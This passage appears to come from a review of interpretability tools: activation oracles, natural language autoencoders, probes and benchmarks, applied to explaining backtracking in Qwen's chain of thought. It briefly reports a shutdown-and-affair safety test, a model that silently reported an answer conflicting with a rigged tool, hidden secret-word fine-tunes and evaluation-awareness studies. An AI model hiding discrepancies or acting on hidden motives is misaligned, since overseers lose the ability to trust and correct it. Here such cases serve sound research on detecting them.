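Another experiment controls for nearby words more strictly. Jakkli and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 25 problems. For example, one version describes a rectangular swimming pool as 25 metres long and 10 metres wide. The other gives its floor area, 250 square metres, but not its dimensions, so Qwen's reasoning becomes visibly confused. The researchers picked 54 neutral stretches of text, such as "That means we only need to", that don't reveal which version Qwen is working on, and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

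| Version of the problem | Where the tokens in the window came from | The oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Qwen's own rollout | 59% |
| Incomplete | Qwen's own rollout | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the rollout on the complete version | 57% |

The important comparison is between the complete version and the copied text, because the tokens are identical and only the context differs. The oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of 54 cases. The percentages correspond to 32 and 31 cases, so in the remaining case the oracle reported missing information for the complete version but not for the copied text, where information really was missing. It also never identified what was missing, although the post's summary reports one success.

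The 78% may have come from differences in wording rather than sensitivity to Qwen's confusion, since the increase vanished once the researchers copied in the text from the complete version.

This result fits text inversion well, but that interpretation depends on the activations at "That means we only need to" containing enough information about the missing dimensions. They may contain little, particularly since the phrase came from another rollout. In that case, no method could have told the two situations apart. A probe on the same activations would have helped settle this. If the probe succeeded, the failure would be the oracle's.

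The researchers did train a probe for a related question, whether a user's stated preference had swayed Qwen's choice between two answers. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.77, and the oracle reached 0.60 when given the whole response. They scored the probe on its own training examples, so its AUROC on new examples would probably be lower. A plain yes or no can also hide a shift in the oracle's probabilities, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that this partly explains such near-chance results.

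In a third experiment, Qwen had to answer arithmetic problems without a chain of thought, so the oracle had no nearby words to draw on. It received activations from before Qwen wrote anything and had to predict Qwen's answer. The correct answers to four of the problems were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138, but the oracle said "the number 10" for all four. The researchers caution that the right number might have been high on the oracle's list of possible answers, which they didn't check. Still, if the oracle can't report Qwen's next number, it seems unlikely to report reliably which number Qwen is about to backtrack on.

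### Vague and invented answers

The oracle's answers are often too general to be useful. A language model judged 49.4% of them vague or generic, across 77 probes of 33 rollouts on subjects from geometry to physics.

One example closely resembles the −4006 turn. Qwen correctly added −6337 and −137 to get −6474, wrote that this was the right answer, and then decided to do "a quick check". Asked what the model was uncertain about, the oracle answered "the accuracy of its initial calculation". That answer would sound reasonable for almost any check of a sum, even one Qwen made out of habit.

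The oracle's more specific answers sometimes contain made-up details. In another rollout, Qwen was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan and had just reached an answer of 20. (The correct answer is 0, presumably because they melt.) The oracle's answer was that the model was missing "the number of fish caught on the first day". This matches the general form of the problem, since both involve counting things over a period of time. The oracle seems to have recovered that form from the activations and filled in the rest with a typical example.

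An explanation that mentions fish is easy to dismiss when the problem is about ice cubes, but an invented doubt about a minus sign would be harder to catch in a problem with many minus signs.

Asking the oracle how sure it is doesn't help identify wrong answers. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, tested four oracles on the secret-word task with 6,000 samples each. When they asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, the oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" nearly every time, and the one for a recent 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. How often an oracle repeated an answer across 20 samples was a much better guide to whether the answer was right. Some wrong answers were words copied from the text the target model had read, as text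 inversion would predict, and others were words from the question to the oracle.

### Where the oracle does better

The oracle did better when it could choose from a list. A language model wrote a multiple-choice question about each of 15 turns, with four options for the kind of change taking place. The oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the tokens in the window, such as ". Wait".

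These scores amount to about 10 and 7 correct answers out of 15, and a gap of three questions could easily be due to chance. The reader scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, although it had almost nothing to read, so the options themselves must have contained clues to the answer. The example in the post doesn't rule out text inversion either. Qwen had reached two results, 168 and 840, and had written "Which is correct?" The oracle then chose the option in which the model was torn between two conflicting results.

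Larger experiments support the general idea that an oracle can hold more information than it writes down. Torrielli and colleagues had their oracles score each of the 20 possible secret words instead of answering freely. Accuracy rose from 41% to 65% for Qwen3-8B and from 23% to 53% for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Almost all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. They were things like "secret" or "password", which take probability away from the actual word.

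That could plausibly also explain some of the vague answers about backtracking. "Uncertain about its calculations" fits so many passages that the oracle may output it instead of a more specific answer to which it also assigns a high probability. But a list of options only helps if someone has thought of the right reason in advance. For −4006, the options might include the last subtraction, an earlier bracket and a routine check. If the real reason were missing, the oracle would still choose one of these.

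The oracle can also predict neighbouring words in a chain of thought better than a reader who sees only the tokens in the window. On a score from 0 to 1 for how well predicted and actual tokens match, the oracle got 0.45 for the preceding tokens and the reader got 0.20. For the following tokens, they got 0.38 and 0.30. The oracle's advantage is about three times as large for text Qwen has already written as for text it is about to write. Explaining a coming backtrack requires information about the upcoming text, while information about the earlier text makes text inversion possible.

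The best evidence that the oracle reads more than text comes from steering. The researchers added a "pirate" direction to Qwen's activations at various strengths and asked the oracle what the model was thinking about. At a strength of 0.15, Qwen's reply to a question about its day was almost the same as without steering, and a language model given the reply detected nothing unusual. The oracle, however, answered that the model was "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". Qwen started to write "Ahoy, matey!" only at higher strengths.

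The reply didn't mention the sea, so the oracle can't have got the idea from it. But a steering vector is unusually easy to detect, because it adds the same direction to the activations whatever the text is about. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may have a similar effect, which would explain why the original tests went so well. Pirates also appear in the oracle's training data, since the paper's example of a personality in the system-prompt data is a model acting like one.

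Doubt about one step of a calculation is probably a weaker and more specific signal. A closer test would be to steer Qwen towards low confidence as it proposes an answer, using a direction like the one Cheng and colleagues found, and ask the oracle whether the model is uncertain. The researchers would know what caused any extra doubt, and the text before the model backtracks would stay the same.

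### Why the result is ambiguous

Jakkli and colleagues call their backtracking results "ambiguous, leaning negative". The results are ambiguous because the oracle gave about 100 specific, correct answers that a reader of the preceding text could not give, and its answers often changed when the reason changed. Text inversion can't explain the pirate result, so the oracle has some ability to read information that isn't in the text.

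The results lean negative because the oracle succeeded only 5% of the time and did worse when experiments controlled more strictly for nearby words. Whenever it correctly updated its answer after an edit, the new answer repeated nearby words. When those words were the same in both situations, its verdicts hardly differed. Even if all 100 remaining answers were genuine insights, a researcher looking at a new turn would have no easy way to tell them from the other 2,200.

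The oracle could also answer from its own knowledge instead of the activations. The researchers asked it about three topics that Qwen is reluctant to discuss, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. With Qwen's activations, the oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 attempts. Without them, it did so in 7 of 9, since it is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen and knows the same facts. It can also do arithmetic, so it could work out a likely mistake in a sum from a few numbers recovered from the activations. The researchers did not run the backtracking test without activations for comparison. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later workshop version of the post, recommends that future evaluations include this comparison.

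The workshop version also reports that the oracle did better on backtracking than on tasks where text inversion couldn't help, and that the oracle's limitations "look fixable". The researchers had already suggested training oracles on chains of thought and rewarding them for admitting uncertainty. They also acknowledge that they may have evaluated the oracle badly. In the −4006 example, it received activations from only a few tokens, and Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle for Qwen3-8B explains backtracking better when it receives more of them.

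## Better training and fairer tests for activation oracles

The oracle that failed to explain most of Qwen's changes of course had no chains of thought in its training data, and it received activations from only a few tokens at a time. Bauer and colleagues addressed both problems in June 2026, using Qwen3-8B. They built a new training set and a benchmark for oracles, and also gave the original oracle more activations.

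### Asking about the rest of the reasoning

The original oracle learned to answer open-ended questions from examples about system prompts. Bauer and colleagues think many of the answers are hard to recover from activations. When an answer is hard to recover, training rewards a plausible guess, so the oracle may have learned to guess vaguely. The questions also concern instructions someone else wrote, not the model's own reasoning.

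For the new training set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought written by Qwen into two parts and wrote a question about the second part. The oracle receives activations from the first part only. Sonnet was told to avoid questions that could be answered by reading the first part, since they would reward text inversion, and questions that can't be answered from the activations, since they would reward guessing.

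If Sonnet split the −4006 rollout after the full stop, it could write the question "What will the model check next?", with "the last subtraction" as the correct answer. This question is much closer to what researchers want to know about backtracking than anything in the original training data. But Sonnet can't see the activations, so it has to guess whether they contain the answer. The answer also comes from a single continuation by Qwen, so it may depend largely on chance. It records what Qwen wrote after "Wait" but doesn't explain why Qwen wrote "Wait".

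### Layers, rollouts and injection strength

Bauer and colleagues also made three smaller changes. The original training took each activation from a layer a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the model. Layer 22, about 62% of the way through, worked best of any single layer, but using layers 21 to 25 together worked better.

They also trained the oracle to predict nearby words in Qwen's own rollouts instead of in web pages. Qwen's activations should be more informative about how a rollout continues than about how a web page written by someone else does, because the rollout's continuation depends on what Qwen was computing.

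Finally, they doubled the strength with which the software injects Qwen's activation v into the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + 2‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

With h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), this gives (3, 4) + 10 × (0, 1) = (3, 14), while the original formula gives (3, 9). The researchers suggest that language models tend to give all tokens similar weight, so a single activation needs extra strength if the whole answer is to depend on it.

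They measured the effects on AObench, their new benchmark. They adjusted its scores for chance, so guessing should score about 0.

| Recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original with Qwen's rollouts instead of web pages | 0.274 |
| Original with the new questions | 0.310 |
| All four changes | 0.435 |

The new questions made the largest difference. The rollouts' contribution is hard to isolate because the new questions also come from Qwen's rollouts. The paper attributes about 0.05 points to the use of five layers, but Bauer and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that using several layers brought no substantial improvement. The evidence for doubling the injection is also weak. FriendliAI's *qwen3 8b ao v3 best steering2p0*, a copy of the researchers' notes on one of their oracles, gives an average of 0.414 over four training runs without the doubling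 and 0.437 for a single run with it.

### What the benchmark measures

AObench combines eleven tasks. In some, the oracle has to find something definite, such as a secret word, the numbers in a sum, or the option Qwen would choose if forced to answer partway through its reasoning. Others test whether the oracle's descriptions are specific and free of invented details.

The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so the new oracle is less vague than the original but still vague much of the time.

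The score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Hallucinations first became more common, then became rarer with the later changes. Bauer and colleagues attribute the initial increase to the new questions, since an oracle that makes specific claims has more chances to be wrong. They don't make clear whether 68.8% was the original oracle's score or the low point after the new questions. The score is an average over four tasks, including predicting numbers and noticing missing information, so part of the rise may reflect better reading of activations rather than fewer hallucinations.

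One task gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. The original oracle had failed a similar test in March, and Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement. An oracle can't pass by recovering only those tokens, but it could still pass through text inversion if it recovers the different earlier text in each context.

Scores for open-ended answers also depend on the language model that judges them. Bauer and colleagues tried to improve the oracle further by rewarding answers that a judge considered specific, insightful and not obviously wrong. Some scores rose and others fell, and the researchers found that the judge couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones, even with explicit criteria. They say the ranking of the recipes stayed the same across training runs, which gives some reassurance about the benchmark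 as a whole.

### Predicting a backtrack and explaining one

AObench includes a task called "Backtracking", in which the oracle predicts whether the model is about to revise its reasoning. At −4006 the right answer would be yes, but an oracle could give that answer by detecting low confidence, or the phrase "the final result should be", without identifying what Qwen will go back to. A better AObench score is therefore not evidence that the oracle explains backtracks better.

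In a separate test of explanations, Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, varying how many tokens' activations it received. For comparison, they asked Qwen3-8B itself the same question, giving it the full text so far.

| Tokens whose activations the oracle received | Average correctness out of 5 | Compared with Qwen reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | Worse |
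| 5 | 1.54 | Worse |
| 20 | 1.94 | About equal |
| 50 | 2.10 | Better |

This suggests that the March experiments, which used windows of a few tokens, underestimated the oracle. It also fits the earlier finding by Ward and colleagues that their best backtracking vectors came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, outside a five-token window. But a longer window also gives the oracle more text to recover, so the rise by itself doesn't show that the extra activations contain doubts or intentions.

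A score of 2.10 is low. The paper doesn't define the five levels, but if a fully correct answer scores 5 and no answer scores below 0, at most 42% of the answers can have been fully correct. If the lowest score is 1, the limit is

(2.10 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 27.5%

and even that would require every other answer to get the lowest score. At the other extreme, nearly every answer might have scored 2 and none might have been right. On a different task, Karvonen and colleagues gave 2 out of 5 to answers that identified the right domain. By that standard, a typical answer about −4006 would be that the model is unsure of its arithmetic.

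The text-only baseline did badly too, and at 50 tokens the oracle beat it by only about 0.16 points. Both may have scored low because some backtracks had no definite reason. The baseline was also only an 8-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might have beaten the oracle at every window size.

These results are for the original oracle, so they show the benefit of a larger window, not of the new training. A fair test of the new oracle should also include the activation from the first position in the context. The oracle almost always received that activation during training, and according to the notes that FriendliAI hosts, its answers become noticeably stranger without it. A researcher who supplies activations from only the last 50 tokens before a "Wait" would leave it out.

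### An oracle that usually answers "No"

Bauer and colleagues also argue that some of the earlier failures came from the way researchers scored yes-or-no questions. Oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. Suppose an oracle has to say whether a user's opinion swayed the model in four responses, and we subtract the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes":

| Response | Logit for "Yes" minus logit for "No" | Written answer |
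|---|---|---|
| Swayed | −0.5 | No |
| Swayed | −1.0 | No |
| Not swayed | −2.0 | No |
| Not swayed | −3.0 | No |

The written answers are right half the time, no better than guessing. But both swayed responses score higher than the other two, so the AUROC is 1. On a real test of this kind, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.83.

This only partly answers the March results, because *Current activation oracles are hard to use* had already reported an AUROC of only 0.60 for this question. The studies used different models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. The 0.60 figure may also be imprecise, because the post describes ten prompts with a stated preference and ten without, and with 20 examples the standard error is about 0.13.

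It's also unclear what an oracle with an AUROC of 0.83 has detected. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a similar test and found that users mostly sway a model when it is already unsure. A baseline that measured only the model's uncertainty about its answer also reached 0.83. The oracle may have been detecting that uncertainty, which would be useful for studying backtracking but isn't what the oracle was asked about.

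*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adopts this way of reading an oracle. It asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and compares the logits of the two words. It asks with the words in both orders, because oracles can favour the option they read last. For backtracking, this method has the same limit as a multiple-choice question, since someone has to think of the right reason first.

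### Agreement among repeated answers

When an oracle answers in its own words, researchers can ask the same question several times and trust the answer only if most of the answers agree. Bauer and colleagues tested this on the secret-word task. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers and required at least eight to match, they kept 19.4% of the cases, and the matching answer was right in 94.3% of those.

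Out of 1,000 cases, that leaves 194 answers, of which about 183 are right. Without the filter, about 466 would be right, so it discards most of the correct answers, but the answers it keeps are much more reliable. That would often be worthwhile for a researcher studying backtracks, who otherwise has no easy way to pick out the oracle's few good explanations.

Torrielli and colleagues needed only five secret words with known answers to turn agreement into a calibrated confidence. Nobody has a similar list of known reasons for natural backtracks, although researchers could build one by planting errors.

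But a reason, unlike a secret word, can be worded in many ways, so someone has to decide when two answers match. Vague answers match most easily, so if an oracle gives "uncertain about its calculations" nine times out of ten and a specific doubt about the minus sign once, the filter keeps the vague answer. Agreement doesn't rule out systematic errors either. The oracle that answered "the number 10" to four different sums would probably have given the same answer on further samples.

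Oracles can also miss something consistently. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words. So if the oracle answers "not sure" ten times when asked what Qwen doubts, that is weak evidence that Qwen has no doubt.

### A text-only model with the same training

Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained another model on the same task as the oracle but gave it the text so far instead of activations. They report in a footnote that it performed about as well, but they don't give figures and consider the result too uncertain to count as strong evidence.

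It is plausible, though, because the oracle is a copy of Qwen and can compute much the same activations itself when it reads Qwen's text. The copy of Qwen3-8B that Li and colleagues trained to predict the effect of hints didn't need activations either.

This weakens the most favourable result on backtracking. The text-only baseline that the oracle beat at 50 tokens was an ordinary Qwen3-8B that had not been trained to answer questions about activations or reasoning. The oracle's small lead may therefore have come from its training and not from reading activations. A test that gave both models the same training would settle this. Ideally, it would also include the comparison that *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends, in which the oracle answers without any activations.

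Even if text-only models matched oracles on every task, Bauer and colleagues would still see uses for oracles. An oracle can help establish whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, which a model that reads the whole text can't do, and it can help researchers audit other models. If the two performed equally well, the text-only model would be the simpler choice for someone who only wants to know what Qwen is about to recheck after −4006.

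### Predicting when reasoning will end

In March 2026, Ivanova and colleagues published nine tasks designed to be hard for a reader of the chain of thought. They tested three kinds of method:

- probes trained on activations
- TF-IDF, a classifier trained on word counts that gives more weight to rarer words
- GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, reading the text with at most a few labelled examples

The task closest to backtracking is to predict whether Qwen 3 32B will end its reasoning within the next 100 tokens. That can be hard to tell from the text. In one rollout, Qwen had to count the ways in which nine baseball players could choose among three ice-cream flavours, with at least one player per flavour, more choosing chocolate than vanilla and more choosing vanilla than strawberry. It correctly found

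252 + 504 + 1,260 = 2,016

ways, and the remainder after dividing by 1,000, which was the required answer, is 16. Qwen then checked itself 13 times without ever changing that answer.

To get reliable labels, Ivanova and colleagues drew 50 continuations from each point in a rollout. They labelled a point "yes" if the reasoning ended 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 continuations, and "no" if it ran for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. They discarded all other points, so the test covers only those where the outcome was nearly settled. Each point came just before Qwen stated an answer, which made many of the "no" cases look as though Qwen was about to finish. They also balanced the cases by problem and by length, since longer rollouts are more likely to be near their end.

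They scored each method by multiplying its success rates on the two kinds of case:

score = (share of "yes" cases it got right) × (share of "no" cases it got right)

Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A method that always predicts the reasoning will end scores 1 × 0 = 0. GPT-5.2 nearly always did so, predicting "yes" in 97% to 100% of cases when it had to answer yes or no. When it gave a score from 0 to 100, its AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.62 in the easier of two settings, so the bias towards "yes" explains only part of its failure.

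All the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on maths puzzles, even when they had trained only on other material, such as chemistry questions and ethical dilemmas. But TF-IDF, which uses only the text, also did much better than GPT-5.2, so the probes' results don't show on their own that activations reveal something about stopping that the text does not. The trained methods had 46,160 examples to learn from about how Qwen behaves before it stops. As with the oracle and the text-only baseline, the difference between the methods may come from training as much as from access to activations.

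Different methods did best on the other tasks. When a prompt included a Stanford professor's opinion, GPT-5.2 was best at telling whether Qwen had relied on it, with a score of 0.77. On unfamiliar questions, its score without examples fell to 0.46, and an attention probe did best with 0.67. Another task was to estimate how undecided Qwen was partway through its reasoning, which is close to the kind of doubt that might cause a backtrack. An attention probe explained 42% of the variation on familiar questions. On new sets of questions, every method typically did worse than always guessing the average, perhaps because the usual level of uncertainty differs so much between sets.

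*When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails*, an earlier version with five tasks, likewise found that task-specific training gave strong results, while general readers struggled on new material. The later *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* added human reviewers. Both they and language models with carefully optimised instructions often did no better than chance. No method was best on every task.

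Ivanova and colleagues didn't test oracles, but Bauer and colleagues trained some on tasks from this collection. Those oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. An oracle therefore seems to offer little advantage over a linear probe for predicting whether Qwen will stop, and the probe takes much less compute.

A probe outputs only a number, however, so oracles could still be worth using if they can identify what Qwen will reconsider. Ivanova and colleagues' labelling method, which uses 50 continuations from each point, would be well suited to testing this.

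## Natural language autoencoders and whether their texts explain

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question, so researchers don't need to know in advance what the activation contains. An activation oracle does need a question, and asking it what Qwen is uncertain about already suggests that Qwen is uncertain about something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method at Anthropic. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and the description's score is the accuracy of that reconstruction.

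### From an activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the target's activation h replaces the embedding of one special token, and it writes four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor reads only this text. It keeps the target's layers up to the one h came from, and a learned final step turns its last activation into ĥ, an estimate of h.

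Training minimises the average squared error, after scaling every activation to length 1:

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If errors of that size are typical, and always guessing h̄ would give an average error of 0.4, the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

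These formulas don't require the text to make sense, and in some early runs it turned to gibberish while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with ordinary fine-tuning. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at a random point and listed what a language model must be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This fine-tuning gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

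Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser's style close to that of Claude's lists.

That style matters for backtracking because each list had to end with an item about the last token and what it implies. At "−4006.", an NLA might well output "final result stated, verification likely to follow". This could reflect something in Qwen's activation, or just be the kind of guess the verbaliser learned to make from Claude's lists.

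### Describing without a question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a question, because the question can hint at what to say. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to find training examples whose prompts had been translated but whose answers had not. An oracle asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker could have guessed yes from the question.

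They also fine-tuned some verbalisers to answer questions, as oracles do. Small changes in wording moved the scores by about 10%. One of these oracles, when asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, invented a rationale about memorable brand names.

However, researchers cannot choose what an NLA's description covers. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer will shut it down and is having an affair. In some responses Claude wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA's descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention this suspicion. So a description of the activation before a "Wait" that does not mention doubt is only weak evidence that doubt is absent.

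### What the evaluations measure

Nobody has a complete list of what an activation contains, so the researchers tested the descriptions on five tasks where they knew one thing the activation should contain. For three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose, though some gains were small. On a classification task, for example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning.

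The verbaliser and reconstructor might have developed a private code that only looks like English. In tests of this, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

However, many of the statements are false. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

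For the −4006 turn, we could therefore probably trust "arithmetic with negative numbers" but should be wary of "a mishandled sign in the last subtraction". Unfortunately, we need the second kind of statement, and a reader of the text could supply the first.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tasks. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues had documented the same weakness in 2025, when a Llama model that read only the input text matched a method that read activations. A benchmark solvable from the transcript can still show that one NLA is better than another, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use theirs, but not that an NLA finds anything the transcript lacks.

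### A tool that returned the wrong answer

The case study closest to our example comes from Anthropic's checks on Opus 4.6 before its release. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although a "Wait" would have been natural.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy there and had not planned to deceive anyone.

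They checked the main hypothesis with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. Its answer drew on both the earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly on the earlier one.

The graph is good evidence that the hypothesis was right. It is less clear how much the NLA contributed, because 491 is the correct answer and a reader of the transcript could also have guessed that the model had done the sum itself.

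### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test for an explanation. In their example, one part of a description lists the apologetic words that activate a state, and the other gives the state's purpose, to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If we replaced the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

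The same could happen at −4006. Suppose the description is "A subtraction has ended in a stated final result, and the model doubts the sign." The first half could be enough to rebuild most of the activation. The second half might improve the score a little even if Qwen was about to check purely out of habit, perhaps because words about signs belong in roughly the right region of activation space.

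One experiment seems to count against this objection. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single statements from descriptions, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing a false statement on a related topic also did more harm than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that we would expect this if the score rewards closeness and true statements are usually the closest. The deleted statements were all about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

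I think the objection is right about the score, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. Šekrst and Geld respond that no other means exist where people most want to use NLAs, since nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Backtracking is easier to check because researchers can sample continuations and count how many backtrack.

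For a cheap check, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the doubtful part of a description. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score gives that part no support. If it does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference:

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where R is the reconstructor and α sets the strength.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already tried such edits. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, with the model ending its line in "mouse" or "house", but some of the lines were odd.

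The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the steering might only have promoted that word. In a second experiment, which avoided this problem, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, steering with the edited descriptions produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

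In the −4006 example, we could change "doubts the sign" to "is sure of the sign", steer Qwen with the difference, and see whether it backtracks less. As with Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction, less backtracking would show that certainty about the sign can prevent the check, but not that Qwen had doubted the sign.

### Identical text, different secrets

The best reply to the transcript objection comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open-weight models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They then applied each original model's NLA verbaliser, without further training, to its copies.

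Three copies of a model, each with its own word, read the same prompt, which contained none of those words. At the prompt's tokens, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. A reader of the prompt couldn't have told the copies apart, so the difference must have come from the activations.

This rules out text inversion as an explanation of the result, but it doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection. The word "moon" identifies a copy's secret but doesn't describe how that secret affects what the copy writes. A secret built in by fine-tuning is also always present, whereas a doubt about one subtraction may last only a few tokens.

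Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make descriptions more accurate. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, they trained a model to reconstruct a short passage from a single activation, and a separate model then answered questions using only the reconstruction. To reduce invented details, they generated several reconstructions of each passage and used DPO to favour those that preserved its gist, details, names and numbers.

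For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the score for correct answers rose from 0.458 before DPO to 0.608 after four rounds. The best competing method scored 0.492, though the comparison didn't include NLAs. In a test on clinical summaries, the model invented patient names far less often than methods trained to answer questions. However, its text became more repetitive. The share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28.4%.

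This shows that training can reduce hallucination, but Zhao and colleagues rewarded their model for recovering the source text, so in effect they trained it to do text inversion well. At −4006, it might correctly recover "−3980 − 26" where an oracle would invent a number, but we would still have to guess why Qwen was about to check.

### How to test an NLA before a backtrack

The closest case to backtracking in the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 kept writing a wrong answer, such as 48, although its own working consistently gave 24. They suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and used an NLA to investigate. Explaining why a model fails to stick to a correction is a different problem from explaining why it backtracks after one proposed answer and commits after another.

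An experiment on ordinary backtracks could reuse Ivanova and colleagues' method of drawing 50 continuations from each point. Researchers would keep proposals after which at least 45 of the 50 continuations recheck the same step, and proposals on the same problem after which at least 45 commit. The NLA would describe the last 20 or so activations before the turn, excluding the one at "Wait". A judge who saw only the descriptions would predict whether the model turns back and what it checks. For comparison, a second model with the same amount of training would make these predictions from the full text so far.

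The choice of layer needs some care. The NLAs in the main evaluations read from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, while Ward and colleagues found their best backtracking direction about a third of the way through. In one of Anthropic's auditing exercises, an NLA reading from just before the midpoint revealed a model's hidden motive, but NLAs reading from the later layer did not.

Correctly predicting what Qwen will check would still not establish why it checks. To test explanations of why a model checks, researchers could follow the design of the secret-word experiment and fine-tune two copies of one model. The first would learn to recheck any sum with a negative result, and the second to recheck any sum that follows the words "should be". Both would recheck after "So the final result should be −4006", but for different reasons, which the researchers would know. To confirm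 those reasons, they could change the result to a positive number and see whether only the second copy still rechecks, as expected.

If the NLA's descriptions of the two copies differed in the right way, neither text inversion nor a lucky guess from the transcript could explain the difference. The test would also address Šekrst and Geld's objection, because the descriptions would have to convey what triggers the check.

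When Torrielli and colleagues did their work, NLAs had been released for four open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, two Gemma 3 models and Llama-3.3-70B), none of which is a reasoning model. DeepSeek made one of its distilled models from Llama-3.3-70B, so the Llama NLA might transfer to it. That NLA worked on copies of Llama with small changes to their weights, but distillation on hundreds of thousands of reasoning samples is a much larger change. Training a new NLA takes a lot of compute. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100s.

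### Words the model is poised to say

An Anthropic paper of July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offers a simpler way to turn activations into words. Its Jacobian lens refines the logit lens by first converting the activation h with a matrix J, which allows for the layers still to come:

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t]

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

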